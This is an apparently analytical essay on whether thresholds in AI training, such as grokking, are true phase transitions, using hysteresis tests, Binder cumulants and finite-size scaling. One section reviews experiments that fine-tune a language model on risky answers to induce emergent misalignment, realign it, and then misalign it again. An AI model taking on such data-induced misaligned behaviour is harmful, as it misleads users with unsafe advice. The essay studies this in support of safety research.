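Le Roux Tardif (2026), in *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?*, is more cautious about a loop in a simulation of AI training jobs that share a limited power supply. Each job alternates between high and low power use. A shared cap slows the jobs when total demand is high, which can synchronize their cycles. The simulation raised and then lowered the strength of the coupling between jobs (the dose) and measured their synchrony on a scale from 0 to 1 (the outcome).

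For nearly identical jobs, where theory predicts a continuous transition, the upward and downward curves differed by as much as 0.08 to 0.10. Le Roux Tardif attributes this gap to runs that had not fully settled and uses it as a baseline for judging other gaps. When the jobs varied more in speed, the gap was 0.68. This control is worth copying, but the varied jobs may settle more slowly than the nearly identical ones, in which case their baseline would be higher.

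The paper lists what it would take to separate a true fold from slow relaxation:

- longer runs
- smaller steps in the coupling
- several sweep speeds
- several system sizes
- a calculation of the unstable state between the two stable ones

It attempted none of these for the loop, but a different check showed that the result was fragile. The simulation drew job speeds from a distribution with such long tails that about 6 per cent of jobs ran backwards in the 0.68 case. Cutting off the tails reduced the gap to 0.058, although an even more varied set of jobs still showed a gap of 0.74.

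Training teams can approximate the last item on the list by starting runs at the same dose but at several levels of the behaviour. In model B at a dose of 0.3, every run moves up, and one starting at 50 per cent reaches 73 per cent after 1,000 steps. In the bistable equation with d_c = 0.5, at the same dose, runs starting just below the unstable state, x = 0.28, move down, while those starting just above it move up. Such a reversal is evidence of two stable outcomes, and a team can look for it long before any run has finished. The early direction is not conclusive, because a real run may change direction later.

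### Genuine loops that close

Waiting longer can also remove the evidence for a real hysteresis loop. A restricted Boltzmann machine is a simple generative network with one layer of units for the data and one hidden layer. It produces samples by repeatedly updating its units at random. In *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models*, Bachtis, Biroli and colleagues (2024) trained such networks on several data sets, including photographs of celebrities. At a certain point in training, the samples split into two clusters.

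To test whether the clusters were separate, they froze the weights and added a field that favoured one cluster. They raised the field, lowered it until it favoured the other cluster, and brought it back to zero, using the last samples at each value to start the next. They varied the speed by running 10, 100, 1,000 or more sampling steps at each value. The samples traced a loop like that of a magnet, because they tended to stay in one cluster after the field had begun to favour the other. This hysteresis occurs in samples drawn from a trained network, so it does not show that training has two stable outcomes.

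Bachtis and colleagues also swept through the saved versions of each network without a field, from the least trained to the most trained and back. With 1,000 sampling steps per version, both directions gave the same results around the split. The split is a continuous transition and should produce no hysteresis loop, so this agreement is a useful check that the samples had time to settle.

The loop in the field would also disappear if the sweep were infinitely slow. The updates are random and the network is finite, so the samples would eventually cross to the favoured cluster. A training run held in place by a barrier would eventually cross it too. Under the barrier law, the waiting time grows exponentially with the barrier's height, so a test 16 times longer only lets runs cross slightly higher barriers. A genuine loop in a noisy system therefore narrows roughly with the logarithm of time,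 whereas the false loop in model B narrows in proportion to 1/T.

More noise speeds this up. When Piszkin and Vural added random variation to the selection pressure, a population with a real fitness valley followed a path closer to that of a population without one. The rate of escape fell exponentially as the population grew, so a test on a small, noisy system may miss a loop that would last much longer in a larger one.

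### Grokking as escape from a trap

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* describes a loop that closes in this way. In it, Ersoy and Wiesner trained a linear network with three layers of weights and 170 parameters on data with two features, one slightly stronger than the other. They varied a penalty on large weights. Above a penalty of about 0.36, the network could keep only the stronger feature, and above 0.42 it could keep neither.

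They trained networks just above each of these values, then lowered the penalty to 0.32, where the best solution uses both features. They compared these networks with freshly initialised ones, using 50 random seeds for each start.

| Start | Features already learned | Epochs until the network had learned both |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | None | About 10 |
| Trained at a penalty of 0.361 | One | About 5,500 |
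| Trained at a penalty of 0.43 | None | Over 10,000 |

The trapped networks barely changed for thousands of epochs and then improved abruptly. The last group took more than 7,000 epochs to learn the first feature, then got stuck again. A two-start test would have shown a large and apparently permanent difference after 5,000 epochs, but that difference would have disappeared by the end of the runs, at 20,000 epochs.

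If noise causes the escapes, the logarithm of the waiting time should rise linearly with the batch size divided by the learning rate, since larger batches and smaller learning rates both reduce the noise. Ersoy and Wiesner measured waiting times at five learning rates and found a nearly straight line, with an R² of 0.991. A lower learning rate slows every process, with or without a barrier, but the fit favours a barrier because a waiting time that was merely inversely proportional to the learning rate would give an R² of only about 0.91 at those five values.

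Ersoy and Wiesner explain the height of the barrier less well. The slope of the line implies a height of 0.15, about 50 times the 0.003 calculated from the loss. They attribute the difference to the many directions in which a 170-parameter network can fluctuate. But in their formula, the correction for these directions is proportional to the noise, so it moves the line up or down without changing its slope. An error in their estimate of the noise would change the calculated height and may be a better explanation.

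The experiment also gives little evidence of how often ordinary grokking works this way. Grokking normally begins from random weights, but the networks that started from random weights here learned both features in about 10 epochs. In another test with only 25 training examples, error on new data stayed high for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply, much as in grokking, but that network had also started in the trap. For non-linear networks, Ersoy and Wiesner rely on earlier evidence of similar transitions and did not measure escape times.

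Theorists also disagree about whether such a loop has to close. *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (2023) studies the same general class of networks and concludes that training noise can make a network lose a feature but has zero probability of making it regain one. Ersoy and Wiesner observed escapes in the direction this rules out. Their theory treats training as a continuous process with random noise, an approximation that the 2023 paper argues misses the one-way jumps. The conflict may come from differences between the two setups. If the one-way result applied to a trapped network, more training would never free it.

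### Misaligned, realigned and misaligned again

Some experiments switch a language model back and forth between good and bad behaviour, which looks like a direct test for hysteresis. *An Emergent Mirage* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. One sequence used risky, safe and then risky answers, for about 700 steps each, and another began and ended with safe answers. The paper measured misalignment by sampling 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions.

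At first the results seemed to show hysteresis, because the same data affected the model differently the second time. Training on the risky answers made the model misaligned, and about 40 safe examples then restored most of its alignment. When the researchers returned to the risky answers, the model stayed aligned.

The researchers could misalign the realigned model again once they matched the answer lengths, so the length mismatch described earlier probably caused the apparent resistance. Longer training would not necessarily have exposed this error, as it would the false loop in model B.

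The corrected result, in which the model can go back and forth, does not rule out hysteresis, because each switch changes the share of risky answers from 100 per cent to zero or back and skips the intermediate doses at which both states might be stable. Magnetised iron also flips every time if the field reverses far enough, and its hysteresis shows only at weaker fields. Switching to safe answers also has a stronger effect than removing the harmful data, since the safe answers teach the opposite behaviour on the same questions.

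A team could use the paired answers for a proper test by taking one copy of the model after the risky phase and another after the safe phase, then training both on the same mixture of risky and safe answers, with matched lengths. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that misalignment appeared somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent malicious data, so the team could sensibly start with mixtures in and just below that range. The speed of recovery on purely safe data is a poor guide to how long these runs should last, because models settle much more slowly near a critical dose. The team would need to extend the training several times and check whether the gap between the two copies keeps shrinking towards zero.

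## Whether the change sharpens with system size

Extending training can show that a threshold is permanent for one model, but not that it is a strict phase transition. Training is noisy, and if the noise can move a finite network between its possible states, the share of time an endless run spends in each state changes smoothly with the dose. (Models A and B leave out this noise, which is why model B's long-run outcome can jump.) Identifying a strict transition therefore requires testing whether this smooth change sharpens as the system grows.

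Suppose a system has N parts that all hack or all stay clean together, and that in the long run it hacks for a share of the time equal to

1/(1 + e^(−N(d − d_c)))

with the dose in arbitrary units. The share climbs from 10 to 90 per cent over a dose range of 4.4/N, which is 0.44 for ten parts and 0.0044 for a thousand. In the limit it jumps. If each part switches independently instead, the average over the parts climbs over a range of 4.4 at every N and never sharpens.

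This test matters when a team runs its sweeps on small models and needs to know whether a gradual change there would become a jump in a large one. A team that wants a safe dose for one model doesn't need it.

### Three checks on a series of sizes

Physicists call this kind of analysis *finite-size scaling*. They measure an order parameter, m, many times at each dose and each size, and look for three things.

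One is sharpening: the curve of m against dose should get steeper as the system grows.

Another is a common crossing of the *Binder cumulant*,

U = 1 − mean(m⁴) / (3 · mean(m²)²)

If m follows a bell curve centred on zero, mean(m⁴) is three times the square of mean(m²), so U = 0. If m is always +m₀ or −m₀, as in a magnet that has settled into one direction, U = 2/3. As the system grows, U moves towards 0 on one side of the transition and towards 2/3 on the other. At the transition, the fluctuations look alike at every size apart from a scale factor, which cancels in the ratio. The curves of U against dose for all sizes should therefore cross at one dose.

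The last is a fluctuation peak that keeps growing with system size. In equilibrium, the slope that Borgs and colleagues analyse is proportional to the number of parts, N, times the variance of m. If the parts fluctuate independently, the variance falls as 1/N, so the slope stays constant as N increases. At a transition the parts fluctuate together, so the peak grows without limit, whereas at a crossover it levels off.

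### Grokking with 19 sets of curves

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues apply all three checks to a small transformer that learns modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a prime p). The dose is the training fraction f, the share of the p² possible questions that are in the training data, and the size is p. The network, optimiser and learning rate stay the same.

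The order parameter, which the researchers call the head–tail contrast, describes the network's internal activity on up to 7,600 questions kept out of training. They measure the variance of the activity along 128 perpendicular directions, divide the sum of the five largest variances by the sum of the others, and take the logarithm. The contrast rises when the network reorganises its activity around a few patterns, a change that earlier work has linked to grokking.

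The main sweep used 13 primes from 53 to 251, ten training fractions from 0.15 to 0.80 and 50 seeds per combination, for a total of 6,500 runs. A follow-up used six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 training fractions from 0.36 to 0.46, again with 50 seeds per combination.

| | Main sweep | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Training fraction at which the Binder curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
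| Drift of the crossings with size | Not significant | Not significant |
| AIC advantage of unlimited growth over levelling off | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest Binder value, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

AIC is a score for comparing how well different formulas fit the same data. Bi and colleagues used it to compare two fits to the height of the fluctuation peak: a power of p, which grows without limit, and 1 − e^(−bp), which levels off. The power law fitted better both times. The curves also sharpened with p. In the main sweep, the Binder crossings also clustered for subtraction and multiplication, and the power law again fitted the fluctuation peaks better. They conclude that the data support a transition and "strongly disfavor" a smooth crossover.

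The researchers leave open whether the transition is continuous or first-order. A first-order transition should make the minimum of the Binder cumulant negative, as happened at the two largest primes. It should also split the seeds near the threshold into two groups, but the researchers found only one.

U can be negative even when the seeds don't form two equal groups. If a share q of seeds has a high contrast and the rest are near zero, then U = 1 − 1/(3q), which is −0.67 when a fifth of the seeds are high. One of the two tests for a split counted only groups of balanced size, so it could miss such a minority. The other, a smoothed histogram, also showed a single peak, so a few extreme seeds could still explain the negative value. The researchers treat the question as unresolved for roughly this reason.

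### Is a larger prime a larger system?

In a magnet, system size is the number of interacting parts. Using p as the size is unusual because increasing it makes the task larger but leaves the network almost unchanged. Bi and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that changing a network's width or depth produces a different kind of model, whereas changing p stays within one family of tasks. They use primes to keep that family uniform, since composite numbers would add algebraic structure. They accept that the network's fixed width of 128 would become a bottleneck at much larger p.

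The defence is partly convincing. In the biography experiments of Gu and colleagues, the critical mixing ratio falls as the model grows, so curves for different model sizes would have no common crossing even if each threshold were real. But raising p also changes the amount of data. At a training fraction of 0.4, the training set has 1,123 questions when p is 53, with each number appearing in about 42 of them, and 63,043 questions when p is 397, with each number appearing in about 317. If what matters is how often each number appears, the training fraction is the wrong measure of data for comparing primes.

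Researchers studying grokking have not agreed on how to measure system size. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses hidden-layer width and tests eight values. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) uses parameter count and compares models with 0.82, 19 and 85 million parameters. It acknowledges that three values of weight decay are too few to test whether the results collapse onto a single curve.

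### Do the two crossings agree?

The crossings at 0.390 and 0.418 differ by less than the spread in the main sweep but by more than the spread in the follow-up. The main sweep had no fractions between 0.35 and 0.40 or between 0.40 and 0.50, so interpolation could explain the difference. The follow-up used larger primes, so the crossing could also have drifted with prime size. Comparing crossings for only the four primes that appear in both sweeps would distinguish between these explanations.

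The choice of crossings matters about as much. Two Binder curves can cross several times, and the researchers kept only the crossings on what they call the dominant branch. Their appendix gives 0.411 for addition, from the original analysis of the main sweep, before they added this restriction.

The follow-up's smaller spread is less impressive than it looks because its fractions cover only 0.36 to 0.46. Crossings scattered uniformly at random over that window would average 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.029. If the reported 0.019 is a standard deviation, the actual crossings are only somewhat more tightly grouped.

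U also depends on where the contrast's zero is set. The contrast isn't symmetric around zero, so U loses its usual limits of 0 and 2/3. Bi and colleagues reply that crossings remain meaningful because U is a pure ratio, but a ratio cancels only a change of scale, not an added constant. Comparing the average variance per direction, instead of the totals, would be equally natural and would add ln(123/5), or 3.2, to every value of the contrast. This would change U, including the sign of its minimum in some cases, and would generally move the crossings. Recomputing the crossings with this definition would require no new training.

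### A lattice whose crossings drift

One example of a misleading crossing comes from a physical system. In *Two temperature scales in the Ising model on the {5,4} hyperbolic lattice*, Jaroszewicz, Mendez and colleagues (2026) simulated microscopic magnets on a lattice of pentagons, with four meeting at each interior corner. This lattice can't lie flat, and it grows outward so fast that the outermost layer holds about 73 per cent of the magnets at every size. Earlier calculations by another method had placed the model's two transitions at temperatures of 1.479 and 2.799.

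The researchers used six sizes, from 241 to 178,081 magnets. The Binder curves cross, but not at either transition. The point where the smallest lattice's curve crosses those of successively larger lattices rose from 1.6145 to 1.6476, away from 1.479, and the rise slowed as if approaching about 1.67. The fluctuation peak of the whole system stayed at about 1.478 at every size.

Two further checks showed that the crossing was a crossover. The crossing temperature varied across the lattice, from 1.40 to 1.50 in the core and from 1.69 to 1.73 at the edge. The sharpening also weakened as the lattice grew. At a true transition, the steepest slope of the Binder curve grows as a fixed power of the size, here the number of layers, but the measured power fell from 1.21 between the two smallest lattices to 0.38 between the two largest.

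Over a limited range of temperatures, the curves nevertheless collapsed well after rescaling. Jaroszewicz and colleagues explain that a good collapse is not conclusive while the amount of rescaling it needs is still changing. They also started the largest lattice from an ordered state and from a random state and got the same Binder curve, which ruled out slow relaxation in that lattice.

The whole-system crossing moved by only 2 per cent while the number of magnets grew 739-fold. In the grokking follow-up, the spread of the crossings is 4.5 per cent of their average and p grows only 2.7-fold, so a drift that slow would be undetectable. The grokking data also cannot show whether the sharpening will continue. Bi and colleagues tried to estimate the corresponding power and got values from 0.5 to 3.0, depending on which sizes they compared. Some of their collapses fitted so closely that they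 suspected overfitting.

### Growing variance and one rejected curve

To check fluctuations, Bi and colleagues multiply the variance of the contrast across seeds by the number of seeds, where a physicist would multiply it by the system size, N. They correctly reply that a constant factor can't affect whether the peak grows or levels off. But this means they are testing only the variance, which can scale differently from the variance multiplied by N. On the hyperbolic lattice, the fluctuation peak grew roughly as N^0.8 while the variance shrank as N^(−0.2).

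A variance that grows with p therefore needs its own explanation. If half the seeds have a contrast of a and half have b, the variance is (b − a)²/4. If networks that generalise reach a higher contrast at larger p, the peak would grow even with the same split of seeds at every size. Dividing the variance by the square of the difference between the curve's high and low levels would remove this effect.

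Variation between seeds also differs from the fluctuations of a system in equilibrium. The researchers use the same training questions for every seed, so the variance reflects only the starting weights and the course of training. Some of the variance may come from networks generalising at different times. Seeds also differ most near the midpoint dose in model A, which has no transition.

The AIC scores are easier to interpret as ratios of squared error. Both formulas have two parameters, so with one peak per prime, an advantage of 11.4 over 13 primes means that the levelling-off curve had about 2.4 times the squared error of the power law. An advantage of 16.8 over six primes means it had about 16 times the squared error.

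That is strong evidence against 1 − e^(−bp), but this curve bends downwards from the start, so it can never rise faster than in proportion to p. A curve for the peak that accelerated at first and levelled off at some prime above 397 would also have fitted better. The researchers say they tested one simple alternative, not every possible crossover. Fitting an S-shaped curve as well would be a fairer test, though six primes are too few to estimate its extra parameter reliably.

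### Forty thousand steps at every size

Every run lasted at most 40,000 steps, with 512 questions per step. Larger primes have more questions, so the same number of steps means far fewer passes through the data.

| p | Training questions at f = 0.4 | Passes in 40,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | 1,123 | 18,200 |
| 149 | 8,880 | 2,300 |
| 251 | 25,200 | 810 |
| 397 | 63,043 | 325 |

Bi and colleagues say they measure the final, stationary regime. They average the contrast over the last 40 logged checkpoints, which cover 1,000 steps. A run may stop early only if it has generalised, continued for another 5,000 steps and levelled off. Runs that have not generalised end at step 40,000, whether or not they have levelled off. A network that has memorised its training data can look stationary for much longer than 1,000 steps before it groks.

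How much the limit might affect the threshold depends on how the time to generalise changes with the training fraction. In small networks without attention layers, Kataria found that this time was proportional to the fraction to the power −2.04. If the same law held here, training four times as long would lower the threshold from about 0.42 to 0.21. Nobody has established that it does, and Kataria notes that the exponent for transformers has yet to be measured.

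If the sharpening is a finite-time crossover, something must also make the curves for different sizes cross at the same point. A difference in speed between sizes would not produce this crossing. In model A, the curves for fast and slow systems meet only at a dose of zero, whereas in model B they meet at d_c, where nothing grows. A difference in variability could produce it, though. Suppose that at f = 0.42 the typical network needs 40,000 steps at every p, but that waiting times vary less between seeds when p is large. The share of seeds that generalise before training stops would then be one half at 0.42 for every prime and would climb more steeply for the larger ones. The curves would sharpen and share a crossing, but both features would depend on when training stopped.

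With Kataria's exponent and the typical variation of 8 per cent between seeds, the climb would have a standard deviation of about 0.016 in training fraction, and halving the variation would halve this width. The weak point of this explanation is that it assumes waiting times match across primes, and there is no obvious reason they should.

The researchers logged each run every 25 steps, so they could test this with the existing records by recomputing the crossing as if training had stopped at 10,000 or 20,000 steps. If the crossing moves steadily to lower fractions as the cutoff rises, the 40,000-step value is a midpoint rather than a critical dose.

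### Grokking as the relaxation of a glass

On a rival account, grokking is only a delay. Glass forms when a liquid cools too quickly for its molecules to settle into their most stable arrangement, and it then relaxes very slowly. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compares memorising to the rapid cooling and grokking to the slow relaxation.

They estimated the *entropy* of a one-layer transformer, which is the logarithm of the volume of weight settings that give a particular training loss and test accuracy. Their sampling method keeps pushing the network away from settings it has already visited. On learnable tasks, generalising solutions filled a much larger volume than memorising ones, and no region of low entropy separated the two. The researchers conclude that grokking is not a first-order transition. This seems to conflict with the barrier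 in Ersoy and Wiesner's account of grokking as noise-driven escape, although the two groups measured different things in different networks.

An optimiser built on the same sampling method learned modular addition about as efficiently as AdamW, with almost no delay between memorising and generalising. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) takes up this account and stresses that AdamW stays at poor solutions for a long time even though better ones are accessible and more numerous. If so, the delay is caused by the optimiser rather than by which solutions are available.

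Bi and colleagues reply that sharpening, shared crossings and growing fluctuations fit a transition more naturally than a general slowdown. The variability example weakens that reply, since slow relaxation with a fixed cutoff can produce sharpening and shared crossings. But the glass result does not refute their claim. Zhang and colleagues used a single prime, 67, and a single training fraction, 0.5, so they studied the change during a run, not across fractions. The absence of a barrier in their result would also be compatible with a continuous transition at a lower fraction.

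### Which limit comes first

A strict phase transition involves two limits, infinite time and infinite system size, and the result can depend on which is taken first because relaxation time often depends on size. Equilibrium physics takes the time limit first, so each finite system reaches equilibrium before its size is increased. Training ever larger systems for the same number of steps takes the size limit first.

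Running systems of different sizes for the same number of steps can create a size effect. For example, noise might carry a system of size N out of its starting state after an average of 10 · e^(N/10) steps.

| Size N | Average wait (steps) | Share that escapes within 40,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,500 | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 220,000 | 17% |
| 200 | 4.9 billion | Almost none |

In a two-start test at this horizon, the smallest system shows no hysteresis and the largest shows a lot. Hysteresis seems to appear at a size near 100, but a longer horizon would raise that size.

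Training all systems for the same number of steps can also hide sharpening. If the growth rate in model B is proportional to 1/N, a system four times as large has a curve a quarter as steep after 1,000 steps, and its midpoint moves from 0.66 to 2.04. A dose measured as a share of the data can't exceed 1, so the threshold seems to vanish in the larger system, although d_c is still 0.2.

The remedy is to lengthen the runs with size, and an older result on learning rates shows how. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, solved a simple network with n hidden units that learns to output zero for a single input. Let f be the output, η the learning rate and λ a measure of the loss's curvature. Each update gives

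f_new = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) · f

λ_new = λ + (ηf²/n) · (ηλ − 4)

When n is very large, the terms divided by n are negligible at first, so the curvature λ stays at its initial value λ₀ and each step multiplies the output f by 1 − ηλ₀. If η is below 2/λ₀, the output shrinks to zero and the curvature hardly changes. If η is between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, the output grows until f² is comparable to n. The neglected terms then reduce the curvature until training becomes stable, and the network settles in a flatter region. If η is above 4/λ₀, the curvature rises and training diverges.

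The growth phase takes about

ln n / (2 · ln(ηλ₀ − 1))

steps. At ηλ₀ = 3 this is 5 steps for a thousand units and 10 for a million. At 2.1, close to the boundary, it is 36 and 72.

If the width n goes to infinity while the number of steps stays fixed, the output never becomes large enough to lower the curvature. Every learning rate above 2/λ₀ then appears to make training diverge, and the boundary at 4/λ₀ can't be seen. If the number of steps instead grows with ln n, all three regimes remain and the boundaries between them become exact. At any finite width the boundaries are slightly blurred, since the curvature still changes by an amount of order 1/n at learning rates below 2/λ₀.

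Lewkowycz and colleagues compared the theory with practical image classifiers, including a wide residual network. The boundary at 2/λ₀ agreed well with the experiments, but networks with the common ReLU activation function could train at learning rates up to about 12/λ₀ instead of 4/λ₀. They noted that giving every learning rate the same number of steps favours the high ones, because a run at a low rate barely leaves its starting point, so they repeated the comparison at equal values of η times the number of steps, the cumulative-learning-rate clock. In one network, the apparent advantage of high learning rates disappeared on this clock, whether or not training ended at a lowered rate. In the wide residual network, high rates still did best when training ended at a lowered rate.
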